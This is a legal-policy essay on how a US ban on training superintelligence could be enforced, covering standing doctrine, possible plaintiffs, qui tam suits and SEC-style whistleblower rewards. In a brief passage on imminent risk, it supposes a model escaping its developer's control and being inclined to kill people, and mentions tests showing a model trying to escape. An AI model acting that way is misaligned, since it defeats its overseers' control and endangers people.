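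People can show an injury much more easily when the government acts against them directly. In April 2026 the Supreme Court let a religious charity challenge a state's demand for its donors' personal details, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) explains. Under a ban statute, a developer that received an inspection order could probably challenge it in court the same day, while people who wanted an inspection would first have to prove that the lack of one had injured them.

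### Could everyone sue?

Someone who wanted the broadest possible right to sue could argue as follows:

1. Death is a concrete injury.
2. A threat to one person is no less personal because everyone else faces it too.
3. An attempt to train superintelligence creates an imminent or substantial risk that the plaintiff will die.
4. The developer causes that risk.
5. A court order to stop the training would reduce it.

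Death is plainly a concrete injury, and precedent supports the claim that a threat can count as an injury even when many people share it. In *United States v. SCRAP* (1973), the Court warned that if widely shared injuries did not count, nobody could challenge the most harmful government actions. In *Spokeo*, it noted that each victim of a mass accident has a personal injury, however many victims there are. The Court does reject shared *grievances*, such as anger that the government is ignoring the law, but fear for one's life is different.

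The argument is weakest on imminent risk, as the suit over the Large Hadron Collider shows. In 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued in Hawaii to block the operation of this particle accelerator under the French-Swiss border. They feared its collisions might produce something that would destroy the Earth, such as a small black hole, and argued that the US agencies helping to pay for it should have studied the danger first. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, according to Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider*.

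Wagner appealed and lost on every part of the standing test. In the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the judges wrote that Wagner had alleged "potential adverse consequences" at most, and that a speculative fear is not an injury. They also found no causation or redress, because the collider was owned and run by the European organisation CERN, which Wagner had never properly served and the US government did not control. A group of physicists, including two Nobel laureates, had argued through the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) that the United States paid only 10 per cent of the cost, so withdrawing the money wouldn't stop the project.

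A suit against an American AI developer would avoid the problems with CERN, because the company that created the danger would be in court and a judge could order it to stop. The ruling that the feared harm was speculative would be harder to overcome, although the decision is unpublished and so does not bind later courts. Someone suing over AI could at least offer better evidence than Wagner did. Eminent physicists told the court that the collider suit lacked credibility, but some AI researchers think their own field might kill everyone, and Congress would have shown that it took the danger seriously by passing a ban.

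Some appeals courts have accepted small risks as injuries. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group challenged exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The exemptions gave each person a lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer of about 1 in 200,000. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that this was enough of an injury to sue. If a training run had a 1 per cent chance of killing everybody, each person's risk of death from it would be 2,000 times as high as that cancer risk.

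But the court had reasoned that two to four of the group's nearly 500,000 members would get cancer because of the exemptions. No such prediction is possible for a catastrophe that kills everyone or no one, since a 1 per cent chance of extinction means a 99 per cent chance that none of the members dies from it. The cancer estimate also came from a well-tested model of ozone and sunlight, while guesses about the risk from AI range from far below 1 per cent to above 50, and usually concern AI in general, not one company's training run.

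Later decisions have been stricter. In *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007), a tyre safety case, the D.C. Circuit required plaintiffs to show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm once that increase is counted. The opinion was by Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to infer that some of the Sierra Club's 700,000 members would probably visit the forests at issue. Mank (2010) expected *Summers* to matter most in the Ninth Circuit, which had been more generous than the D.C. Circuit to plaintiffs who claimed an agency had skipped a required procedure. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where many of the largest AI developers are based.

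A judge who followed *Clapper* would also ask what has to happen between the training run and the plaintiff's death. The run has to succeed, the developer has to lose control of the model, and the model has to be able and inclined to kill people. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances are 50, 20 and 50 per cent, each assuming the previous step has happened. The overall risk is then 5 per cent, a risk that would be intolerable in an aircraft. A judge might still call it speculative, because nobody can show a basis for any of the three figures.

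In one respect, causation is easier to show than in climate cases. In *Washington Environmental Council v. Bellon* (2013), the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit over greenhouse gases from five oil refineries because the refineries' contribution to global warming was too small to trace to local harm. A single AI model, however, could cause a catastrophe by itself. If a judge accepted that the danger was substantial, it would be odd to find that the company building the model had not caused it.

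*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is a good reply to the developer's probable argument that stopping one company achieves nothing if others carry on abroad. Massachusetts challenged the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and the agency objected that emissions in China and India would cancel out any benefit. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that slowing or reducing a harm is enough for standing. American transport produced about 6 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide at the time. If only a handful of developers can train a model near the frontier, one of them may account for a larger share of the danger than American transport did of emissions.

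So everyone's standing depends on whether a court accepts the risk as imminent or substantial. The present Supreme Court probably would not accept it without much more specific evidence, such as test results showing that a particular model was already trying to escape its developer's control.

### Five possible plaintiffs

This section uses the earlier example of a company that secretly trains a banned model for three months in a rented data centre. It assumes that somebody has discovered the training and that the ban statute lets any person sue. The table gives predictions, since no court has decided such a case.

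| Plaintiff | Injury | Standing | Relief available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried citizen | Risk of death | Probably not | None |
| Neighbour of the data centre | Noise or fumes | Probably, while the training lasts | An order to stop the training; perhaps penalties |
| Rival company that obeys the ban | Lost customers or investment | Probably, if the developer is close to selling the model | An order to stop the training and surrender the model |
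| Group denied a report that the statute requires | Missing information | Probably, if the group needed it for something specific | An order to publish the report |
| State | Harm to its land or its residents | Uncertain, but better than the citizen's | An order to stop the training and surrender the model |

Joining a campaign group doesn't help the worried citizen, because a group that sues for its members needs at least one member who could sue alone. *Alliance* makes it hard for a group to sue over its own expenses. In April 2026 the full Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, relied heavily on that case when it ruled that two legal-aid charities and a county could not challenge a Texas immigration law, according to 600 Camp's *Organizational Injury Standing* (2026).

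#### The neighbour

Any judge would be familiar with a neighbour's complaint. Residents near xAI's power plant, for example, have brought a proposed class action over its noise, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

People living near a data center might be able to sue to stop dangerous AI training there because the cooling fans are loud. The Supreme Court accepted a similar kind of injury in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), in which people living near planned nuclear plants challenged a law that capped the industry's liability for accidents. Part of their injury was that the plants would warm nearby lakes. The Court did not require the injury to be connected to the legal objection; it was enough that the plants would not exist without the law.

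The developer's best defence would be that the landlord would immediately rent the same chips to a lawful customer, so stopping the training wouldn't make the site any quieter. The neighbour would then have to show that the chips would sit idle for a while, or that the banned training was unusually noisy.

A plaintiff also needs standing for each kind of relief. A neighbour's complaint about noise from the chips could justify an order to turn them off, but not an order to hand over the finished model, because storing it makes no noise. Once training ends, the neighbour no longer has a case, even if the statute makes possessing the model a continuing offence.

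Penalties raise a further difficulty because a court may require plaintiffs to connect their injuries to particular violations. This happened in the long fight over ExxonMobil's refinery and chemical complex in Baytown, Texas, where some homes are only 2,000 yards from the fence. A trial judge found 16,386 days of violations and imposed a $19.95 million penalty. An appeals panel then required the environmental groups to make that connection for their members' injuries, which cut the count to 3,651 days and the penalty to $14.25 million. Exxon argued that the groups had matched injuries to only 40 days.

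All 17 participating judges of the Fifth Circuit then reheard the case. In *Environment Texas Citizen Lobby v. ExxonMobil Corporation* (2024), the court upheld the smaller penalty because the case had gone on too long, and did not rule on what standing requires. Seven judges explained in a separate opinion that penalties exist to deter future violations, so neighbours need to show only a continuing threat, not an injury for each past day. Jaffe (2024), in *The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Really Doesn’t Want to Decide*, counts nine votes to uphold the smaller penalty but only one judge who preferred it. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in June 2025, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Preparing for Environmental Citizen Suits in the Gulf Coast Region*. A neighbour suing over a data centre in Texas or Mississippi should therefore keep a diary of the noise, in case a later panel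 requires injuries to be matched to violations day by day.

#### The rival

Lost sales are the kind of injury courts recognise most readily, and recent rulings have favoured businesses. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge the EPA's approval of California's electric-car rules. The rules applied to carmakers, not fuel companies, but the Court thought it common sense that fewer petrol cars would mean less demand for petrol.

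*Bost v. Illinois* (2026) may also help rival AI companies. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), the US Supreme Court let candidates challenge a rule on counting late postal votes whether or not the rule was likely to make them lose. The Court did not want judges to become "political prognosticators". A rival AI company could argue that it, too, is entitled to a fair contest and need not predict how many customers it will lose. The analogy is imperfect, since candidates have a special interest in how officials count votes.

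The rival's loss is imminent if the developer plans to sell the model next month. An imminent loss is harder to show if the developer keeps the model for internal research, because the rival then has to predict what the research will produce and who will buy the results. But unlike the neighbour's injury, the rival's continues after training ends, so a court could still remedy it by ordering the developer to surrender the model.

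#### The group without its report

If the statute required developers to list their large training runs in a public register, people denied that information might be able to show an injury. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters wanted an organisation to disclose its political spending, and the Supreme Court held that people are injured when they can't get information a statute makes public, even if millions of others can't get it either. In *TransUnion*, the Court added that the missing information must have consequences for the plaintiff. Bloomberg Law's *Will Public Information Suits Clean Up Standing Mess?* (2026) reports that lower courts remain confused about how *TransUnion* applies to public-disclosure laws, and that the Supreme Court passed up a chance to clarify this in March.

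A group that audits AI companies or advises a city on emergency planning would have a stronger claim than one that is merely curious. The group could ask only for the report, since an order to stop training would not supply the missing information. An accurate report would still expose the secret training run, and the agency could no longer say it didn't know. The developer could defeat the suit by filing the report before the group sued, as the manufacturer did in *Steel Co.*, but it would then have to disclose the run.

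#### The state

States have sued over dangers from outside their borders for more than a century. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), the Supreme Court let Georgia sue two private companies whose smelters, just across the state line, were damaging its forests and crops. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Court relied on that case to give states "special solicitude", and accepted a rise in sea level over the coming century as a present threat to Massachusetts's coastline. A state suing an AI developer could claim to protect its residents' lives and its own hospitals, power grid and computer systems.

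Massachusetts had already lost land to the sea, but no state has yet been harmed by superintelligence. The special treatment might persuade a judge to accept a more distant or less certain harm, but probably not a purely theoretical one.

A suit against the federal agency would be harder still. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court held that two states had no standing to demand more immigration arrests. The Court said *Massachusetts* was different because it involved the denial of a petition that a statute allowed. Legislators could use that distinction by giving each state a right to petition the agency to inspect a suspicious data centre, and to challenge a refusal in court. The agency would reply that whether to inspect is an enforcement decision, like whether to make an arrest.

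### Drafting around the problem

Congress could try to help the worried citizen by declaring in the statute that any unlicensed training run above the threshold puts everyone in the country at substantial risk of death. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote in a separate *Lujan* opinion that Congress may define injuries and chains of causation that courts had not recognised before, if it identifies the injury and connects it to the people who may sue. *TransUnion* gives Congress less room, because judges must respect its view but decide for themselves whether the harm is real, and Congress may not "simply enact an injury into existence".

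A congressional finding would still be worth including, because the dispute is largely about facts and judges often defer to legislators' predictions on technical subjects. It would carry more weight if Congress held hearings and explained why it chose the threshold. Under *TransUnion*, judges also look for a resemblance to harms that courts have traditionally recognised. Supporters could cite nineteenth-century American cases in which courts sometimes treated a large store of gunpowder in a town as a nuisance before anything exploded. Those cases help show that a danger can count as a harm, but they don't support allowing a large number of plaintiffs, because they concerned people close to the powder.

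Article III does not bind state courts, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989), so Congress could let people without federal standing bring claims under the ban statute there. If a developer moved such a case to federal court and then objected that the plaintiff lacked standing, the federal court would usually send it back. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *TransUnion*, wrote that the company's victory might push similar claims into state courts.

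But each state has its own rules. North Carolina's supreme court held in 2021 that the state's constitution requires no actual injury when a statute gives someone the right to sue, while Texas largely follows the federal test. A developer would have a reason to incorporate and train in a state like Texas. State judges also generally can't give orders to federal agencies, so suing in state court works only against developers.

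California's Proposition 65 lets anyone acting in the public interest, injured or not, sue a business that fails to warn people about toxic chemicals, and keep a quarter of any penalty. Businesses receive thousands of notices of alleged violations a year. The state's unfair-competition law also let uninjured people sue until 2004, when voters limited that right to people who had lost money or property. Lawyers had used the law to extract settlements from small businesses, such as garages and nail salons, over minor breaches. An AI licence rule would apply to far fewer companies, so a large number of suits is less likely, but a state legislature would still have to expect the complaint that lawyers would abuse the right to sue.

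Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, suggested in *What's Standing After Lujan?* (1992) that Congress give a bounty to citizens who win their cases, so that each plaintiff has money at stake. He argued that the injury requirement was a modern invention, and that early American statutes had let uninjured people sue for a reward. Scalia's opinion in *Lujan* had distinguished the unusual case in which a statute offers a cash bounty to a winning plaintiff who sues a private party for the government's benefit.

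Scalia closed off much of that opening in *Steel Co.* The citizen group had asked for its legal costs, and he wrote that a plaintiff can't gain standing by suing for the cost of the suit. Relief has to remedy an injury that existed before the plaintiff went to court. A $10,000 prize for proving that a developer trained a banned model has the same defect, because the winner had lost nothing when the model was trained. Congress can avoid the defect by giving the private plaintiff a share of the government's own claim. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that a relator in a qui tam suit has standing on that basis.

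## Qui tam suits: suing in the government's name for a share

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 because contractors were cheating the Union army. The Act covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the federal government, or knowingly avoids paying money they owe it. Recklessness about the truth counts as knowledge. Private people, as well as the government, can sue under the Act, and thousands have done so since Congress improved the terms for them in 1986.

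### From sealed complaint to payment

The U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* sets out the procedure. The relator files a complaint with the court and gives the Justice Department a copy, along with nearly all the important evidence. The court keeps the complaint secret for at least 60 days, and judges often extend that period for years at the department's request. The defendant doesn't receive the complaint until the judge allows it.

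The seal would hide the suit from a developer in the middle of a training run, whereas the 60-day notice before a citizen suit would warn it. Investigators could ask for a search warrant the day after the relator filed. But if they did nothing, the relator would have to keep the suit secret while the training continued.

Before the seal expires, the department decides whether to take over the case. If it does, it controls the case and can settle over the relator's objection if a judge finds the settlement fair. If it declines, as it usually does, the relator can continue alone, and the department can still join later if it has a good reason.

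A losing defendant pays three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each false claim, currently about $14,000 to $28,000. Suppose a contractor sends 50 invoices totalling $2 million for work it never did. It would owe $6 million in damages and $700,000 to $1.4 million in penalties. If the government joins the suit, the relator gets 15 to 25 per cent of the total, or about $1 million to $1.9 million. If it doesn't, the relator gets 25 to 30 per cent, or about $1.7 million to $2.2 million. The defendant also pays the relator's reasonable legal fees.

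A judge can reduce the share of a relator who planned the fraud, and a relator convicted of taking part gets nothing. If people could go to prison for breaking the ban, the researchers who know most about a secret training run would have reason to fear a conviction, and few would sue unless prosecutors first promised not to charge them.

Under the first-to-file rule, only the first relator can sue over a given set of facts, so two engineers who know about the same fraud each have a reason to file quickly. That would be useful against a training run that lasts three months. Without the rule, a relator might do better by waiting, because damages grow as the fraud continues.

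The court must also dismiss a suit if substantially the same allegations have already appeared in the news media, a federal report or certain federal hearings, unless the government opposes dismissal. This *public disclosure bar* stops strangers from copying a newspaper story into a complaint and claiming a share. It doesn't apply to an "original source", such as an insider who told the government before the story came out.

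The bar would probably also block a suit by a campaign group that found a suspicious mismatch in a federal register of training runs, the kind of public record that citizen suits over water pollution depend on. A qui tam clause would therefore help insiders much more than campaigners.

### What the suits recover and deter

Relators filed 1,297 qui tam suits in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, about a third more than the previous record of 980. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* attributes more than $5.3 billion of that year's settlements and judgments to qui tam suits. Health care accounted for over $5.7 billion of the overall total.

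The government has not collected all of this money. According to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*, the total includes a $1.6 billion verdict against the drug company Janssen, which has appealed. The jury found nearly 160,000 false claims, and penalties make up more than three-quarters of the award.

The amount of fraud the suits prevent is harder to measure. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) studied four groups of large, successful cases about Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. For each group, it compared spending on the challenged treatments with spending on other kinds of care that had been rising similarly but was not affected by the lawsuits. Spending on the challenged treatments then fell well below the comparison. Medicare saved an estimated $18.9 billion over five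 years, while the settlements totalled $1.9 billion. Federal agencies and courts spent less than $108.5 million on whistleblower cases in 2018.

These cases were among the most successful, so a typical suit presumably saves much less. Only 35.7 per cent of the health care suits in the data recovered any money. The median suit took 964 days, more than ten times as long as a 90-day training run. The savings also came from an industry in which many providers bill for the same treatments and can learn from each other's settlements. But only a few developers could break an AI ban, and a single violation might do the harm the ban is meant to prevent.

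Leder-Luis also describes when a relator and lawyer who care only about the expected money will sue:

π × s × R > C

Here π is the chance of winning, s is the relator's share, R is the amount the defendant would pay, and C is the cost of suing, including the harm to the relator's career. Because R depends on money the government has already lost, the reward can be small even when a suit would prevent a great deal of future harm. This problem is extreme for an AI ban, because when an insider discovers a secret training run, the government may not have lost any money, and triple damages would then be zero.

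### Why relators have standing

Jonathan Stevens, a former employee of Vermont's environmental agency, accused it of overstating the hours its staff had spent on projects that the EPA helped to fund. The first issue in the Supreme Court's *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000) was whether he could sue even though the alleged fraud had cost him nothing.

Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, reasoned that Stevens had standing because the False Claims Act gives the relator part of the government's claim for damages. Someone who takes over another person's legal claim can sue over that person's injury, as a debt collector does after buying an unpaid bill. The prospect of a reward was not enough to give Stevens standing, since someone who bets on the outcome of a case also has money at stake but can't sue.

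He also relied on history. English informers had sued for a share of fines since the fourteenth century, and the first US Congress passed several laws that let Americans do the same. One, from July 1790, let a private person sue anyone who traded with Indian tribes without a licence, and keep half of the forfeited goods. That law is a close precedent for rewarding someone who exposes unlicensed AI training. But English informers also used obsolete laws to harass people, and Parliament repealed the last of the English informer laws in 1951.

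Stevens lost all the same, because the Court held that the Act does not let private people sue states.

### The president's powers

In *Stevens* the Court left open whether qui tam suits violate Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the president. A relator decides whom to accuse in the government's name and, if the government does not join, how to run the case. Critics argue that this is law enforcement and that only people answerable to the president may do it.

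Defendants usually rely on three clauses of Article II. The Vesting Clause gives the president executive power. The Take Care Clause makes the president responsible for faithfully executing the laws. Critics object that relators take over the discretion this involves, according to Warner Norcross + Judd's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Constitutional Challenge to the False Claims Act’s Whistleblower Provisions*. The Appointments Clause governs how federal officers are appointed.

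Relators sue in the government's name over the government's injury, so they can't use Judge Brown's answer to the Article II objection in the xAI case, which was that citizen-suit plaintiffs sue in their own name over their own injuries. The theory that gives relators standing therefore also strengthens the objection.

The main test of that objection is *Zafirov*. Clarissa Zafirov, a Florida doctor, sued her employer and several related companies in 2019, alleging that they had defrauded Medicare. In September 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed the case because Zafirov had not been appointed in the way the Appointments Clause requires. It was the first decision to hold the qui tam provisions unconstitutional, according to Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Landmark Constitutional Challenge*.

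On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, overturned that ruling. The judges reasoned that an officer holds a continuing position, while a relator's role ends with the case, cannot pass to anyone else and brings at most one payment. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) stresses how much the judges left undecided. They sent the arguments about the Vesting and Take Care clauses back to Mizelle, who had already found that relators exercise "core executive power". Akerman's *Control Was the Question, Continuity Was the Answer* (2026) notes that they also did not address whether the government keeps enough control over relators.

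Lower courts have mostly upheld the Act's qui tam provisions. The Fifth, Sixth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits had already rejected challenges to the Act, according to Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). But two Fifth Circuit judges have questioned their own court's precedent. Justice Thomas has written that there are "substantial arguments" against qui tam suits, and Justices Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett want the Supreme Court to consider the issue in a suitable case. Janssen's appeal raises all three clauses, but it has gone to mediation, so it may never produce a ruling. A ban that relied mainly on relators could lose its main means of enforcement if the Supreme Court ruled against them.

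### The government's power to end a suit

Defenders of the Act point out that the government can stop a relator. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), a doctor accused a consulting firm of helping hospitals overcharge Medicare. The Justice Department declined to join the case, but years later it decided the case was taking too much of its staff's time and asked the judge to dismiss it.

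The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that the government can seek to have a qui tam suit dismissed once it has joined, even if it joins late. The relator is entitled to a hearing, but the judge should deny the government's request only in exceptional cases. The government need only argue reasonably that the suit's burdens outweigh its benefits, even if the relator has a credible reply.

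This makes a qui tam suit a poor remedy when the government opposes the ban. The False Claims Act expressly gives the government the power to end a private party's suit, a power Judge Brown could not find in the Clean Air Act. An administration whose armed forces depended on a developer's model could join the relator's suit, cite military needs and have the case dismissed. A relator can help enforce the ban when an agency is short of staff or hasn't heard about a violation, but probably not when the government wants the training to continue.

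Congress could require the government to give stronger reasons for dismissing an AI case. But reducing the government's control over suits would make the Article II objection harder to answer. When the Ninth Circuit upheld the False Claims Act in a 1993 case against Boeing, it relied partly on the government's power to take over and end suits.

### False statements to obtain federal money

If Congress passed a ban, relators could use the existing False Claims Act against some developers that broke it. If a federal contract required a developer to obey the ban, and the developer certified that it did while secretly training a banned model, each invoice could be a false claim. Federal contracts with AI developers can be large. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded four developers contracts worth up to $200 million each.

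The relator would have to prove that the false statement was *material*, meaning it could influence the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court explained this test in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). A teenager died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic, and her parents discovered that staff who had treated her lacked the required licences. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, using codes that implied its staff were qualified.

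The Court held that a misleading half-truth like this can be a false claim even if nobody expressly certified anything. But it called the materiality standard "demanding", and a breach isn't automatically material just because the contract labels the rule a condition of payment. A breach is probably material if officials regularly refuse to pay when they discover similar ones, but paying in full despite knowing about it is strong evidence that it isn't. An AI developer would therefore have a strong defence if officials knew about its breach and kept paying because the army needed its model.

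Damages would be another problem. If the chatbot the government bought works as promised, the developer will argue that the government lost nothing. Courts sometimes treat the full price as the loss and sometimes subtract the value of what the government received. If a judge found no loss, only the penalties would remain, and for 12 monthly invoices they would total at most about $340,000, which a developer could easily afford.

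The nearest precedents are the cybersecurity cases that the Justice Department continues to bring against contractors. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with security weaknesses. The former manager who brought the suit received $1.9 million. The government maintained that Illumina's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had hacked a machine. A relator in an AI case could likewise argue that a false promise to obey the ban is fraud even before the model harms anyone.

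The Act wouldn't apply to a developer that takes no federal money, though, and a company with federal contracts could try to put a secret training run in a subsidiary that has none.

### A share of the ban's own penalties

Congress could close that gap by adding civil penalties to the ban, with a qui tam clause that gives relators a share of them.

Such a clause would test how far the reasoning in *Stevens* extends. Scalia described the relator as holding part of the government's "damages claim", but a developer that trains a banned model at its own expense has taken nothing from the Treasury, so it would argue that the government has no loss to share.

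The developer would probably lose that argument. Scalia identified two injuries to the United States, the loss of money and the injury to its sovereignty when someone breaks its laws. He did not say that only a financial injury can support a relator's suit. Several of the early laws he cited, including the one on unlicensed trade, punished conduct that cost the government nothing.

The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, addressed this question in *Stauffer v. Brooks Brothers* (2010). A law then in force fined companies that falsely marked products as patented in order to deceive the public, and gave half the fine to whoever sued. Raymond Stauffer, a patent lawyer, sued the clothing company over bow ties marked with patents that had expired decades earlier.

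The trial judge ruled that Stauffer lacked standing. The appeals court reversed, holding that a violation of the marking law "inherently constitutes an injury to the United States" (quoted in Arnold & Porter, 2010). According to Faegre Drinker (2010), the trial judge was wrong to read *Stevens* as covering only financial injuries. The appeals court did not rule on a separate argument that the marking law was unconstitutional (Mondaq, *The Federal Circuit Rejects Attempt to Narrow Standing Requirements*, 2010).

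In *United States ex rel. Kurt Bunk v. Gosselin World Wide Moving* (2013, via Justia), the Fourth Circuit also let a relator sue for penalties alone. The case involved companies that moved household goods for the US military. It is weaker support for an AI clause because the claims were still for federal money.

These decisions don't bind the Supreme Court, which has become more suspicious of plaintiffs who weren't harmed themselves. Drafters would also need to leave the government a real stake in each case. In *Magadia v. Wal-Mart* (2021), the Ninth Circuit declined to treat a California labour law as a true qui tam statute, partly because the state had given up its whole claim and kept too little control. An AI clause should therefore expressly assign the relator only part of the government's claim and let the government take over the suit.

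A licence fee would strengthen the relator's case. The False Claims Act already covers people who knowingly avoid paying what they owe the government, and the Justice Department uses it against importers who evade tariffs. If the ban statute charged a fee for every training run above the threshold, due as soon as the run crossed it, a developer that trained in secret would owe the fee and be hiding the debt. A relator could sue for three times the fee, and the government would have lost money, as in *Stevens*.

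An ordinary fine probably wouldn't have the same effect, because courts generally don't treat a penalty that nobody has imposed yet as a debt. The fee would also have to be set outside the tax code, because the Act excludes tax claims. And the fee would work only for training that a developer could have licensed, since Congress would not sell permission to build superintelligence.

The reward also depends on the size of the penalty. Renting 3,200 H100 chips for 90 days at an assumed $2 an hour each costs just under $14 million. A penalty of three times that would be about $41 million, and a 20 per cent share about $8 million. If the relator had the same chance of success as the health care suits in Leder-Luis's data, the expected reward would be about $3 million before the lawyer's cut. That is more than the equity Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI, but a senior researcher might have far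 more to lose. Relators are also paid only from what the government collects, so they could get nothing if the developer ran the project through a shell company with no assets.

The false-marking law shows how high rewards for trivial violations can go wrong. In December 2009 the Federal Circuit ruled that the fine, up to $500, applied to each falsely marked item. People then searched everyday products for expired patent numbers and filed what Morgan Lewis' *Standing Delivered* (2010) calls an "avalanche" of claims. In 2011 Congress ended the public's right to sue for the fine. Unlicensed training runs would be much rarer than mismarked products, but late or incomplete paperwork might not be. Congress could limit the qui tam clause to unlicensed training and possession of a banned model.

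Even a large penalty wouldn't stop a training run in progress. Congress could let relators ask for an emergency order to switch off the chips, but Scalia's theory justifies a relator's suit by their share of the money, and such an order yields no money to share. The relator would be acting purely on the government's behalf, which would invite the Article II objection.

A more cautious clause would let only the Justice Department seek emergency orders but give it just 10 days under seal to decide. The department could get an extension only if it had already asked a court to stop the training. If it did nothing, the seal would lift. The developer would then learn of the suit, but so would Congress, the press and any rival company with standing to bring a citizen suit.

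## Paying for tips: the SEC programme and the evidence that rewards work

Under a whistleblower reward programme, an insider only has to give information to the agency, whereas a relator has to find a lawyer, write a complaint and perhaps run a lawsuit for years. Because the agency brings the case, the insider doesn't have to show standing, and the programme avoids the objection that a private person is using the president's powers.

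The SEC runs the best-known American reward programme. Congress created it in 2010 by adding section 21F to the securities laws through the Dodd-Frank Act, its response to the financial crisis. The SEC had recently been humiliated by its failure to expose Bernard Madoff's fraud before he confessed in 2008, even though Harry Markopolos, an investment professional, had been warning it since 2000 that Madoff's returns were impossible. A reward wouldn't have helped in that case, because the SEC already had the tip.

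### From tip to payment

Under section 21F, the SEC must pay people who voluntarily give it original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. The whistleblowers in a case share between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains how these conditions work in practice.

A tip is voluntary only if it arrives before the SEC or certain other authorities ask the person about the subject. Original information can include the person's own analysis, so an outsider who spots a fraud in public figures, as Markopolos did, can qualify. The information must also have helped, so the SEC refuses claims from people whose tips the investigators never received or didn't use.

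Whether a case meets the threshold for an award depends on the sanctions that a court or the SEC orders, but the size of the award depends on how much the SEC collects. In September 2025 the SEC granted an award to a whistleblower who had identified key witnesses and documents and helped staff understand complicated transactions, but it paid no money because it had not collected any from the defendants.

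If the SEC collects $10 million, the largest possible award is $3 million. Since 2020 the SEC has presumed that whistleblowers who have done nothing wrong should get the full 30 per cent when that comes to $5 million or less. If it collects $100 million, the award could be from $10 million to $30 million. The SEC then considers how important the information was and how much the whistleblower helped, but it can't cut the percentage merely because the award would be large.

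The SEC's enforcement division first vets the tip, and the whistleblower can apply to a separate office for payment only after a successful case. The whole process can take several years, according to Financial Advisor's *SEC Payouts to Whistleblowers Plummet Despite Record Surge in Tips*.

Whistleblowers can stay anonymous if a lawyer files for them. The lawyer checks the client's identity and keeps a signed copy of the form, and the SEC doesn't learn the name until it is about to pay an award. The employer could still work out who sent the tip from its contents, for example if it describes a meeting that only five people attended.

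People who took part in the wrongdoing can still collect an award, but the SEC may reduce their percentage, as it did for four awards in fiscal 2025. Anyone convicted of a related crime gets nothing, and people who planned or directed the misconduct can't count the resulting sanctions toward an award. The programme also gives no immunity from prosecution. The lack of immunity is tolerable in securities fraud, where a bookkeeper may see the false accounts without having written them, but it is a serious gap for the researchers in a secret training run.

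Paying a percentage creates an obvious temptation to wait. If the penalty grows with the violation, an insider who reports today gets a share of less money than one who reports next month. Suppose the penalty grows by a fraction *g* over the month, and there is a chance *h* that a colleague or an inspector exposes the violation first. Waiting pays if

(1 − *h*) × (1 + *g*) > 1

If growth is 10 per cent and the chance of losing the race is 5 per cent, the left side is 1.045, so a purely greedy insider waits. If the chance is 15 per cent, the left side falls to 0.935 and the insider reports. The SEC gives insiders another reason to report early by cutting awards for unreasonable delay, which it did eight times in fiscal 2025.

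Under an AI ban, whistleblowers would be much more tempted to delay reporting if the penalty were a multiple of what the training had cost so far. That cost doubles between the end of the first month and the end of the second, so waiting that month would double the reward and raise its expected value unless the chance of someone else reporting first was above one half. Cutting the whistleblower's share from 30 per cent to 10 for a month's delay would remove this incentive, because the reward would fall to two-thirds of its original size.

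Employers can use contracts to keep insiders quiet. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone "to impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC brought a record 11 cases under the rule in fiscal 2024, according to Arnold & Porter (2024), including settlements with seven public companies whose agreements made employees give up any whistleblower award. In one of that year's cases, J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over agreements that let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact the agency on their own initiative.

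The SEC can bring these cases even if no whistleblower was silenced, because the agreement itself is the offence. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, the SEC counted 23 cases over impeding reports by April 2023, but only five over retaliation.

Rule 21F-17 already applies to some AI companies. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI, alleging that its agreements had required staff to waive their rights to rewards. But it protects only reports of securities violations, so a ban statute would need its own version of the rule.

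### How few tips earn money

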